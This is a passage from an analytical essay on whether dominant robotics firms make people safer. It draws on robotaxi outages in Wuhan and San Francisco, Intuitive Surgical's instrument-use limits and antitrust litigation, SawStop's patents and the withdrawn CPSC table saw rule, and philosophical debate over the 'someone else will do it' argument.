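Vipra and Korinek give the main argument on the other side, that competition may push AI companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a company in a concentrated market may take more account of the risks it creates. One reason could be public trust. A bad accident makes people distrust every company's robots, and a monopolist bears all of that loss, while a company with a tenth of the market bears only about a tenth of it. But Vipra and Korinek were writing about general-purpose AI models. Robot injuries are easier to trace to a manufacturer, which may then have to pay for them, so robot makers already have more reason to be careful.

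A dominant company may also be hard to regulate, even though one company should be easier to watch than ten. Smith and Wansley make a similar point about regulating a few robotaxi companies instead of millions of drivers. But Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the company they oversee. A regulator will also find it hard to threaten a company with suspension if a whole city relies on its cars.

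Without rivals, it would be harder to tell whether the company was still careful. Company A's rate of 4 looks good because its rivals' rate is 20. If A were the only maker and its rate rose to 8, outsiders would have no rival's rate to compare it with. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers will have the same problem if few people still drive.

Waymo has built its safety record through more than fifteen years of testing with Alphabet's money, which supports Vipra and Korinek's point about pressure. But it did so with competitors in the market. Patient funding seems to have mattered more than dominance, and a company can have patient funding without dominating its market.

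### One fault in many machines

A *common-mode failure* is one fault that disables or endangers many machines at once because they share a design. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer estimated that the fault affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026). *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes passengers climbing out into traffic and others stuck on an expressway. Police said nobody was hurt, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

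Stopping may be sensible for one robotaxi with a fault, but much less so when a hundred stop at once. Help was also hard to reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), one passenger repeatedly pressed the car's emergency button and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Baidu had probably staffed its helpline for a few stuck cars at a time.

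The same report blames a fault in the remote cloud computers that the cars rely on. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) says that by late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. This makes it hard for other companies to check whether they have the same weakness.

Having several companies only partly limited the damage. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that two competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, kept their existing services running. But the government responded to Baidu's outage by suspending new licences for every company, so for about three months neither competitor could add cars or enter new cities. The government began issuing licences again in July, and Baidu's cars were back in three Wuhan districts by early August.

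Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares Wuhan to a milder stoppage in San Francisco. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of the city, and its traffic lights went dark. Smith and Wansley write that many Waymos stopped in the street, some of them in intersections, and that Waymo suspended its service until the next day. Waymo's cars run essentially the same software, so many of them got stuck for the same reason. Some human drivers also handle dark traffic lights badly, but they don't all make the same mistake at once.

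The example of Company A shows how splitting a market affects this risk. Suppose each maker has a 1% chance each year of releasing a bad update that seriously injures the users of 1 in 100 of its robots, and that 300,000 of A's 600,000 robots move to a new rival that had none.

| | A has 600,000 robots | A and the new rival have 300,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one bad update in a year | 1% | about 2% |
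| Expected injuries a year | 60 | 60 |
| Injuries from one bad update | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Splitting the market between two companies makes a bad update about twice as likely and half as damaging. Two disasters in a century that each injure 3,000 people may still be better than one that injures 6,000. Hospitals can treat 3,000 people more easily than 6,000, and customers of the unaffected company can keep working. A very large disaster might also lead a government to ban all the robots, including the safe ones.

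But if the new rival's robots are as dangerous as the other rivals', the split also causes 480 more ordinary injuries a year, or 48,000 over a century. Each injury in the 6,000-person disaster would have to count as much as nine ordinary injuries for the split to be worth it. If the new rival is as safe as A, the split causes no extra ordinary injuries. The risk of common-mode failure is therefore a good reason for A to want safe competitors, but only a weak reason to give up customers to dangerous ones.

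A can also reduce the risk by itself. If it sends each update to 1% of its robots first and watches for problems, a bad update injures 60 people instead of 6,000. This only works for faults that show up quickly, and it doesn't protect against the failure of a cloud service that all the robots use. A hacker could also attack every robot at once. Smith and Wansley note that if hackers force one robotaxi company to ground its fleet, a competitor with different security could pick up its riders.

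Market shares can make a market look more diverse than it is. Google supplies control models to several robot makers, so a fault in one of those models could affect robots from all of them. If A gave every rival its contact-detecting stop, one flaw in the stop could likewise affect all million robots. That risk seems worth taking because the stop is much easier to test than a control model.

### Living at one company's discretion

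Even if A charged fair prices and never sent out a bad update, some people would object to depending on it. On the republican view of freedom, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with their life at will, even if that never happens. The standard example is a slave with a kind master.

Someone who relies on a home robot to get out of bed is in a far better position than a slave, but the company could still change the terms or end the service. Smith and Wansley point out that a robotaxi company that wants to make money will own roughly enough cars for a busy Tuesday morning, which may be far fewer than a city needs to evacuate before a hurricane. A household that gave up its own car could no longer leave whenever it liked, and would depend on how many spare vehicles the company chose to keep.

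There is a similar worry about video. Robotaxis film the streets they drive through. Waymo says it generally gives footage to the police only under a warrant or court order, and that it tries to narrow requests that are too broad. If that is true, Waymo is behaving well, but unless a law requires this, it could change its policy.

People depend on water companies and subways without feeling oppressed. Smith and Wansley observe that many New Yorkers who could afford a car live happily without one, partly because a public agency sets the subway's fares and service. Voters have some influence over that agency, but Waymo's riders can influence Waymo only by taking their business elsewhere.

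A robotaxi company, even a dominant one, may also make people who cannot drive more independent. A blind person who used to wait for relatives to offer a lift now depends on Waymo instead, but may be much freer.

The objection is therefore strongest against power that nobody can check. A cap on market share does little to limit such power, since even a company with a small share can dictate terms to customers who can't afford to switch or have their machines repaired by anyone else.

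### Surgical robots

Surgical robots are a good test of this objection because the dominant company defends its control as a safety measure. A surgeon using Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci sits at a console and steers instruments through small cuts in the patient. Koh writes that patients report less pain and shorter hospital stays than with older methods, so the robot probably protects patients. The United States has more than 5,000 da Vincis and only a few dozen surgical robots from competitors.

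Each instrument on the robot's arms contains a counter, which Intuitive typically sets to ten uses. Each activation lowers the count by one, however short or gentle the use, and the instrument stops working at zero. Intuitive says the limit reflects engineering constraints and patient safety. But one of its founding business plans described a business built on recurring revenue from high-margin instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed.

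Both can be true, and the evidence does not settle how much each matters. Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses, and Intuitive tested the instruments only up to that number. Rebotix, which had found a way to reset the use counter, tested a representative sample through 29 uses and saw no deterioration, but it stood to profit from that result.

Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a family-run repair company, offered instruments with reset counters for 40% less than new ones. About six hospitals used them for about six months with no evidence of harm to patients. That is reassuring, but the instruments were used far too little to rule out a rare failure. Intuitive argued in court that neither SIS nor Rebotix had answered a request for clinical proof that the service was safe.

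Intuitive then wrote to the hospitals that they had broken their contracts and that it might stop accepting service calls for their robots. All of SIS's customers stopped using its service. A hospital that found Rebotix's tests convincing could not safely act on its own judgment, because its surgeons needed a robot that only Intuitive would maintain.

SIS sued in 2021, and the case went to trial in January 2025, but the jury never decided it. The judge ruled that SIS had to prove, among other things, that hospitals did not generally know about the restrictions when they bought their robots. SIS had no such evidence, so it accepted a judgment against it and appealed. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, argued alongside SIS that the judge had used the wrong test. However,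 the FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* formally supported neither side.

The appeals court reversed the judgment on August 13, 2026. Koh reasoned that buyers' knowledge matters only if they can use it to choose another company's machine, and Intuitive had over 99% of the market. The court also found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Intuitive's process for approving outside repairs was illusory. SIS said the "dozens" of products Intuitive had approved were things like detergents and instrument trays. Intuitive later approved modified instruments from two companies, but only in settlements after they sued.

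Intuitive asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision created a new way to bring monopoly claims over secondary markets (Koenig, 2026, *Surgical Robot Co. Says 9th Circ. 'Expands' Antitrust Law*). The court refused on October 22 (Kim, 2026, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Surgical Robot Antitrust Fight*), and SIS's claims now go back to the trial court. In the same week, Intuitive announced a $450 million settlement with hospitals that had accused it of monopolising da Vinci servicing (Clough, 2026, *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*). A judge still has to approve the settlement.

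The appeals court said it took no view on whether Intuitive's controls were good for patients, and the jury never got to consider SIS's claims. Ten uses may be a sensible limit, but Intuitive chose it, ran the tests behind it, profited from it and could punish hospitals that ignored it. Intuitive could have given up some of that control, for instance by publishing its tests and letting an independent laboratory decide which reset instruments were safe. Patients would have kept the benefits of the da Vinci, and Intuitive would mainly have lost some instrument revenue.

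## Setting the standard that others build on

Intuitive's rules bind only the hospitals that use its robots. A leading company gains broader power when its rivals' machines must match its design.

Some standards, like those of ISO, are documents that a committee writes and companies choose to follow. Others are laws, and a company that ignores them can't sell its product. A *de facto standard* is a design that others must follow because most of the market already uses it. If most warehouse robots flash an amber light before they move, workers learn to step back from amber. A new company whose robots flash blue may get someone hurt, so it has a strong reason to use amber even though no law requires it.

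A de facto standard can become a formal one, because committees often write down what the biggest companies already do, and regulators often draw on those committees' standards. Rivals then have to change their machines to comply, while the leader has little to redesign. If the leader also holds a patent on the only practical way to meet the standard, every rival must pay to license it.

The public can also benefit by getting a minimum level of safety sooner. In the example of Company A, fitting A's contact-detecting stop to its rivals' 400,000 robots prevents 400 serious injuries a year. The most careless rivals are probably the least likely to fit it unless their customers or the law require it, so introducing a standard five years earlier could prevent up to 2,000 serious injuries.

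### The saw that stops when it touches skin

The best-documented parallel is the table saw, a woodworking machine with a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes wood into the blade by hand. Saws from SawStop, an Oregon company, run a weak electrical signal through the blade. When a person touches the blade, their body absorbs part of the signal, and the drop triggers a spring that jams an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about three thousandths of a second and drops below the table.

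Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented the device in 1999 and tried to license it to the big saw makers. According to Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013), Ryobi sent him a signed agreement in January 2002 with a royalty of 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to as much as 8% if the technology spread widely. Gass returned it so that Ryobi could correct a small typing error, and Ryobi never sent it back. Ryobi's former general counsel later testified that SawStop had been asking too much.

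The saw makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute (2006), gave its side in a letter to the US regulator. It called an 8% royalty exorbitant. It also complained that Gass would not compensate manufacturers if the device failed, and that he wanted to own any improvements they made to it. When the manufacturers evaluated the device, it was only a prototype and tended to trigger by mistake on wet wood.

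The royalty alone can't explain the refusal. According to a 2011 opinion of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, one of Ryobi's saws sold for $179 at Home Depot, so a royalty of 8% of its wholesale price would have been less than $15. The regulator later estimated that injuries cost society $411 a year for every small portable saw in use. But injured users and their insurers bear most of that cost, while the manufacturer would have paid for the royalty, the redesign and the parts, which SawStop put at $58 a saw in 2012. The complaint about improvements is stronger. A company that paid to make Gass's prototype reliable would have had to give him the results, and he could then have licensed them to its competitors.

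The manufacturers also feared lawsuits. According to minutes quoted in Salon, the institute's liability committee noted that its members' exposure had grown once SawStop showed its saw at a trade fair. Juries might blame other manufacturers for amputations that SawStop's technology could have prevented. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer whose hand had slid into a Ryobi saw, after Gass testified that a skin-sensing saw would almost certainly have spared him serious injury. The First Circuit upheld the award. An invention can therefore raise the level of safety that courts expect of a whole industry before it appears in any standard. The pressure on saw makers was modest, though. About 150 people had sued by 2013, but only three cases had reached a jury, and only Osorio had won.

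SawStop accused its rivals of agreeing to shut it out. In 2015 an appeals court let that claim go ahead but dismissed the claim that the rivals had rigged the committee that wrote the industry's voluntary standard, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *SD3, LLC v. BLACK & DECKER (U.S.) INC., NO. 14-1746*. SawStop lost in 2018 because it had sued too late, so no jury decided whether its rivals had agreed to shut it out, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018).

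### The attempt to make it compulsory

In April 2003, SawStop's founders and others petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for household products, to require such technology on all table saws. The company began selling its own saws the next year. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in 2023.

The proposal, CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), limits how deeply a saw may cut a finger but lets manufacturers choose how to meet the limit. A tester moves an artificial finger into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second, and the cut must be no deeper than 3.5 mm. The limit comes from research by UL, a standards organisation, which found that finger cuts become much harder to treat beyond about 4 mm. The commission subtracted half a millimetre because the test finger lacks the outer layer of skin. In the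 commission's tests, a SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm deep.

The faster a hand hits the blade, the deeper the cut. The Power Tool Institute argued that when a saw throws the wood back at the user, a hand can hit the blade at up to 200 inches (about 5 metres) per second, about five times the test speed. CPSC replied that hands were unlikely to exceed 0.37 metres per second, but its source for that figure was Gass, who had a financial interest in the answer. Real accidents are better evidence. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations with no severe injuries, although it had earlier acknowledged two reports of amputations.

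The two sides also disagreed about costs. The first column of the table combines SawStop's estimates with an injury count from the National Consumers League, which supports the rule. The injury count appears in Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The second column gives the Power Tool Institute's figures. The estimates come from different years.

| | SawStop and its supporters | Saw makers |
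|---|---|---|
| Relevant injuries a year | 54,850 | about 31,900 |
| Extra cost of a small portable saw | at most $150 | $100 to $800 before royalties |
| Retooling | $200,000 to $700,000 for a first model | $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer |

The injury counts differ mainly because the institute counts only people who went to an emergency room. It argues that anyone cut by a moving blade would go there, but CPSC estimates that nearly half of blade injuries are treated by a doctor or clinic instead.

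CPSC in effect used SawStop's estimate as its low figure for the cost of a small saw and the midpoint of the industry's range as its high one. It concluded that the rule would cost $208 million to $401 million a year and bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The net figures are somewhat too high because CPSC counted every blade injury as prevented, although it assumes that the technology removes only 90% of injury costs. Correcting for this gives a net benefit of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

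The result depends heavily on the value placed on pain and suffering, which make up 69% of CPSC's injury costs. If only medical bills and lost work count, the benefit is roughly $980 per small portable saw, which is above CPSC's low cost estimate of $338 but below its high estimate of $1,210. Ignoring the pain of losing a finger would be strange, but people who value it differently, such as a hobbyist and a surgeon, could disagree about the rule while using the same figures.

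Supporters of the rule could also be careless with numbers. The National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) puts the cost to consumers at $30 million to $35 million a year, compared with $4.2 billion in injury costs. Divided by the sales CPSC expected without a rule, the consumer cost is about $54 a saw, which would barely pay for the parts.

CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people would keep an old saw or cut wood with a more dangerous tool. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the US government, said that most, if not all, small saw makers would leave the market.

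The industry's own standard had not solved the problem. Since 2010 it had required an improved blade guard, but users often take guards off to see what they are cutting. Emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2010 and about the same number in 2021. UL proposed adding a limit on the depth of cut in 2015 and again in 2016, and both ballots failed. Salon describes the committee behind these standards as dominated by the industry. Such a committee is unlikely to adopt even a good standard if it helps one small competitor and hurts the others.

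### How SawStop used its patents

Bosch developed a rival to SawStop's system. When a hand touched the blade of its Reaxx saw, a small explosive charge pulled the blade below the table without ruining it. In CPSC's tests, the Reaxx's cuts were 1.8 to 2.5 mm deep, about the same as SawStop's. SawStop complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission (2017), where a judge found that the Reaxx infringed two of the four patents in dispute. The commission then barred Bosch from importing or selling it. SawStop (2017) said Bosch had left it no alternative. The two companies settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back to the United States.

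SawStop used its patents to obtain the Reaxx order, which kept a rival's protective technology off the market. It had good reasons to enforce its patents, since investors had put in $3 million after the big manufacturers turned the invention down. But the company could have asked for a royalty and left the Reaxx on sale.

SawStop had become less willing to license as its own sales grew. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters that the toolmaker Grizzly gave to the regulator. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that SawStop would earn less from Grizzly's royalties than from selling the same number of saws. He said this would change if the government made the technology compulsory, and that SawStop would then offer licences to all manufacturers. When Grizzly asked again in 2023, SawStop's chief executive wrote, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our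 near future."

Gass's reasoning makes commercial sense, because licensing one competitor loses sales while a legal requirement brings royalties from the whole industry. But the refusal to license also gave the regulator's critics their best argument. In October 2023 Commissioner Feldman (2023) wrote to SawStop and its German parent company asking for a list of their patents and a commitment to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The parent company's North American head had said in 2019 that it would not work out a licence structure while doing so looked futile.

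In February 2024 SawStop made a smaller offer, to open one patent, number 9,724,840, once a rule took effect (Yaniz, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*). Its chief executive said that opponents of the rule had named this patent as their main obstacle. The company held more than 100 others. That May it sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer whose saw lowers the blade when a hand comes near, over three different patents (Bloomberg Law, *Table Saw Maker Says Austrian Rival Infringes ‘Safety System’ IP*, 2024). CPSC had pointed to Felder's system as evidence that manufacturers would have a choice. SawStop's chief executive had told the commission that the company was not a gatekeeper, and Commissioners Feldman and Dziak replied that the lawsuit showed it was "very much a gatekeeper" (*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, 2024).

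The Felder case settled within three months, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*. In September 2025 the FTC urged the commission to drop the proposed rule, saying it would force manufacturers to use one company's patented technology. The rule did not require that technology, but a patent owner willing to sue could have come close to forcing manufacturers to use it. The commission withdrew the proposal later that month and said in the Federal Register that it does not intend to finish the rule.

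By then more than 22 years had passed since the petition. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023), a commissioner who supported the rule counted about a million injuries and 65,000 amputations in the first 20 years. Because people keep saws for ten years or more, an early rule would have prevented only some of these, but probably still a very large number.

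A binding promise from SawStop in 2003 to license all its patents at a modest fixed royalty would have removed one of the main objections to a rule. That might not have been enough, since only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported a rule, and many woodworkers wanted to choose their own risks. But SawStop would have given up little, because without a rule it has no industry-wide royalties to collect.

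Felder now sells the K 700 PCS, a cheaper saw with its system, in the United States. Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market* gives a starting price of $14,998 and says users can reset the system by pushing a button, without replacing anything. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, so hobbyists who want this protection still have little choice.

### Volvo's seat belt and Mobileye's safe distance

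Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed it as a single strap that holds a person's chest and hips and fastens with one hand. The company patented the belt but let other carmakers use the design for free. US rules required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, and NHTSA estimates that belts cut the risk of death for front-seat occupants by about 45%.

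Opening Volvo's patent left every carmaker free to fit the belt, but it did not get people to wear it. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven did, and use rose quickly after states began to require it.

Volvo also had less to lose than SawStop. It made its money from cars, and giving away its seat belt design didn't hurt sales and probably helped them, since Volvo became famous for safety. SawStop sold only saws, which people bought for the safety device. A leading humanoid maker is more like Volvo, unless customers choose its robots mainly because they are safer.

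Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a formal model of safe driving in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of its rules gives the smallest safe gap between a driverless car and the car ahead:

gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here *v* is the driverless car's speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The driverless car takes time *t* to react, may still be accelerating at *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead brakes no harder than *B*.

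Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. If *t* is half a second, *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 40 metres. If the designer assumes that the car ahead can brake at 6 at most, the gap shrinks to 32 metres, and the car behind could hit one that brakes harder. Whoever chooses these assumptions decides how cautious the car is.

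In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. An engineer from Intel, which had bought Mobileye, chaired the working group. The standard lists the behaviours of other road users that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not require Mobileye's formula, and it leaves the numbers to developers and regulators.

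This is a good way for a leader to influence a standard, because rivals can meet it with their own software. Mobileye gave up little, since a rule about distance is worth much less than the system that detects the other car. It also gained a say in how safe driving is defined. Its model aims for a car that never causes a crash, which is easier than avoiding every crash it could. A company that helps write the definition can choose one that its own product meets, even if it never charges anyone to use it.

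### Humanoid robots before 2028

The standard that humanoids will most need, for robots that fall over when they lose power, is still years away. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports on the ISO project to develop it, ISO 25785-1, from a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. The project covers any industrial mobile robot that has to keep balancing, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels, because the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid.

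ISO approved the work in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, aiming to publish around May 2028. Franklin called that fast for a standard, but it is slow for this industry. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and even at that rate manufacturers would ship about 100,000 more before the standard appears. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

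In that time, a dominant maker could establish what a humanoid does when it starts to fail, such as kneeling or freezing, and workers would learn to expect it. It could decide how close a person can come before the robot slows down, and customers would lay out their warehouses around that distance. It could also build a wireless stop button that works only with its own robots. In a warehouse with three makers' humanoids, a supervisor would then need three buttons and might grab the wrong one in an emergency.

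No humanoid maker is that dominant yet. A supplier of control models might become that dominant first, since robots with the same model may react to people in similar ways. ISO has a new group working on datasets for humanoids, and the company with the most robots in use will probably have the most data to offer it.

ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin noted that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification, so patents on the methods in a standard are important. ISO asks patent holders whether they will license for free, license on reasonable terms or refuse, and it keeps a patented method out of a standard if the owner refuses. That policy would have forced SawStop to answer Feldman's question early. But the policy does not set a price for a "reasonable" license, and it does not cover de facto standards, which no committee has voted on.

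### Should the leader open the safety floor?

The argument for opening it has four premises:

1. Some way of preventing injuries will become the minimum that every robot needs.
2. The leader's patents cover the practical ways of doing it.
3. If the leader refuses licences or charges a lot, some robots will go without it or get it later.
4. The leader can recover what it spent by selling its own robots.

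If all four are true, the leader should give the technology away or license it cheaply to everyone, and should bind itself to do so before anyone depends on it. Waiting makes this harder because a patent becomes more valuable as the market grows around it. SawStop, for example, wanted to license its technology in 2002 but no longer wanted to in 2011.

SawStop's history supports the third premise, although the saw makers and the regulator caused much of the delay. The second premise is often doubtful, since Bosch and Felder found other methods, although SawStop sued both companies. The fourth premise holds for Volvo but not for a small inventor with one product.

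Leaders may invent fewer safety devices if they have to give away their best ones. This is a serious worry for companies like SawStop, whose founders left their jobs to develop a device that the big manufacturers had not bothered to invent. But it is a better reason to charge a moderate royalty than to refuse licences. Suppose Company A spent $200 million on its safety stop, and its rivals sell 80,000 robots a year. A royalty of $500 a robot would bring in $40 million a year and repay A in five years. If the stop prevents 10 serious injuries a year per 10,000 robots and each robot lasts five years, the rivals would pay about $100,000 for each injury prevented. CPSC values a table saw injury that puts someone in hospital at more than $500,000, so the royalty would be well worth paying.

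An early standard could also fix a poor design in place. If the 2003 petition had led to a rule requiring SawStop's brake, that rule would have excluded Bosch's and Felder's systems, which do not destroy the blade. Limiting the depth of cut instead avoided most of this problem. Tests can also favour one design. A block of conductive rubber can stand in for a finger with SawStop's sensor, which reacts to electrical properties, but a camera that recognises hands might ignore it. CPSC therefore let testers choose a different artificial finger. For humanoids, a limit on how hard a falling robot may hit a person would be better than a rule that it must kneel. Even a good limit can become outdated, and ISO reviews its standards at least every five years.

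The leader might also worry about helping careless rivals, who could advertise A's stop and win customers from A while their robots remain more dangerous. In the example, this matters little. With the stop, the rivals' robots cause 10 serious injuries per 10,000 a year, against A's 4. Even if A lost all its customers to them, a million robots would cause 1,000 injuries a year, slightly fewer than the original 1,040. The danger is greater if the stop makes rivals' robots acceptable in places that had no robots before. Another 400,000 of them, doing work that was not dangerous before, would cancel the whole gain.

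A contact-detecting stop is also of little use to someone who wants to hurt people, because they would switch it off, but a control model that makes a strong robot more skilful could help them. A leader can therefore open its stop, test methods and injury data while keeping its control model closed, much as Google opened ASIMOV-Jailbreak but kept Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed.

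## The argument that less careful companies will get there first

The *replacement argument* is the claim that holding back is pointless or harmful because someone less careful will do the same thing. A leader that keeps its control model closed, or stays out of a market, leaves room for another company, and if that company is reckless, the leader's caution could get people hurt. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarises a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that criticising AI companies would mostly discourage the careful ones, "and the reckless ones will get there first."

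The argument has four premises:

1. Others will get the technology soon anyway.
2. They are less careful than the leader.
3. The leader's presence displaces them or improves their conduct.
4. The leader's push does not speed them up.

Suppose Company A has built a humanoid robot strong enough to lift patients, and no care home uses such a robot yet. If A enters this market now, it will have 60,000 robots in use, which will cause 4 serious injuries per 10,000 robots each year. Its rivals will enter in five years either way. If A stays out, they will sell 100,000 robots, which will cause 20 serious injuries per 10,000 robots each year. If A enters, they will sell only 40,000. The table counts serious injuries over ten years, leaving aside any that the robots prevent.

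| | A enters now | A stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 640 | 1,000 |
| Rivals would never have come | 240 | 0 |
| Rivals are as careful as A | 320 | 200 |
| A's customers are all new, and rivals sell as many robots as before | 1,240 | 1,000 |
| A's entry brings rivals in at once | 1,040 | 1,000 |

If any one premise fails completely, A's entry causes more injuries than it prevents. A premise can fall somewhat short, though. With everything else as in the first row, A's entry still lowers the total if rivals would have come within eight years, or if their robots are more than twice as dangerous as A's. But small shortfalls in several premises can together cancel the benefit. If the rivals' rate is 12 instead of 20, and A takes 40,000 sales from them instead of 60,000, the total is 600 whether or not A enters, even though every premise is still partly true.

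### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would be better off without the research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer too, so if the excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for almost anyone.

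Glover could not simply dismiss the excuse, because he thought that acts should be judged by their results. He looked for results that the scientist had left out. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful work, which whoever takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and the scientist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence in it and sell too. Glover calls this a spiral.

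He admits that such effects are sometimes too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may influence nobody by refusing. Bertrand Russell, the most famous British philosopher of the time, could have influenced many people by refusing. A market leader is more like Russell, because rivals copy its products and investors watch its decisions. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a worse excuse for a leading robot company than for a small one, unless the leader's presence also makes its rivals more careful.

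Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, a chemist in poor health with small children and few prospects, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. A careful company deciding whether to enter a dangerous market is in much the same position. Williams objected to the idea that George should obviously accept. He thought that a person's deepest commitments are not just one more consideration to weigh, and that asking George to set them aside attacks his integrity.

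Glover replies by discussing a principle from the Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. He thinks someone who follows it too strictly lets other people be harmed to keep their own hands clean. He argues that we can admire a person who cannot bring themselves to do something terrible and still think they made the wrong choice.

Williams's objection is a good reason for an engineer to resign from a robot company, but a weaker one for the company to leave the market, since a company has no conscience of its own to betray. George can also slow the research down by doing it badly, whereas a company that wants to displace reckless rivals has to compete hard. The harder it competes, the more clearly it shows those rivals that there is money to be made, so displacing them without speeding them up may be very difficult.

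In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) adds that replacement rarely stops after one step. If George refuses, the chemist who takes the job leaves another post, which someone else fills, and so on. Similarly, a rival that moves into care homes after A stays out needs engineers and factory space, and it may take them from its warehouse business. If that business would have hurt people, some of the injuries the rival's robots cause in care homes replace warehouse injuries instead of adding to the total.

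MacAskill (2014) defends similar reasoning about careers in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*. He uses replaceability, the idea that someone else would otherwise take the job, as one of four reasons for taking a well-paid job and giving the money away, and defends this choice against objections based on harm and integrity. The reasoning is more convincing for careers than for robotics companies, because a bank will behave in much the same way with one more or one fewer good applicant, while a robotics market may behave differently without its leader.

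### Every competitor can say it

Any company can make the replacement argument about any other. Waymo could make it about Tesla, Tesla about a Chinese carmaker, and the Chinese carmaker about Waymo. Each only has to believe that it is more careful than the rest, which is easy to believe about yourself.

Suppose three companies are equally careful, and each one's robots cause 10 serious injuries a year per 10,000 robots. Each company would prefer to spend five more years testing. But each thinks its own rate is 4 and the others' is 20, so all three enter now, and 100,000 robots go into use five years early. In those five years the robots cause 500 serious injuries that would not otherwise have happened, and no company has displaced a less careful one, because all three are equally careful.

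A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. Glover doubts that this helps, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If the description includes the fact that somebody else would have done it anyway, we usually get the same answer as before. In a race, though, other companies' decisions are partly reactions to yours. When everyone rushes because everyone else does, asking the question just shows that premise 4 is false.

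A company might reply that it speeds the others up only a little. Glover answers this kind of argument with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, ten companies that each bring dangerous robots forward by a few months share responsibility for bringing them forward by years.

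A leading company that believes its rivals are less careful needs evidence that an outsider would accept. It could ask itself whether a rival making the same case with equally good evidence would persuade it.

### Whether the technology is coming anyway

Grace thinks people assume too quickly that a valuable technology must arrive. She lists several that people have slowed or stopped out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and human genetic modification. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes, though no treaty required it. Technologies can also develop slowly when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 what mould did to bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until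 1939.

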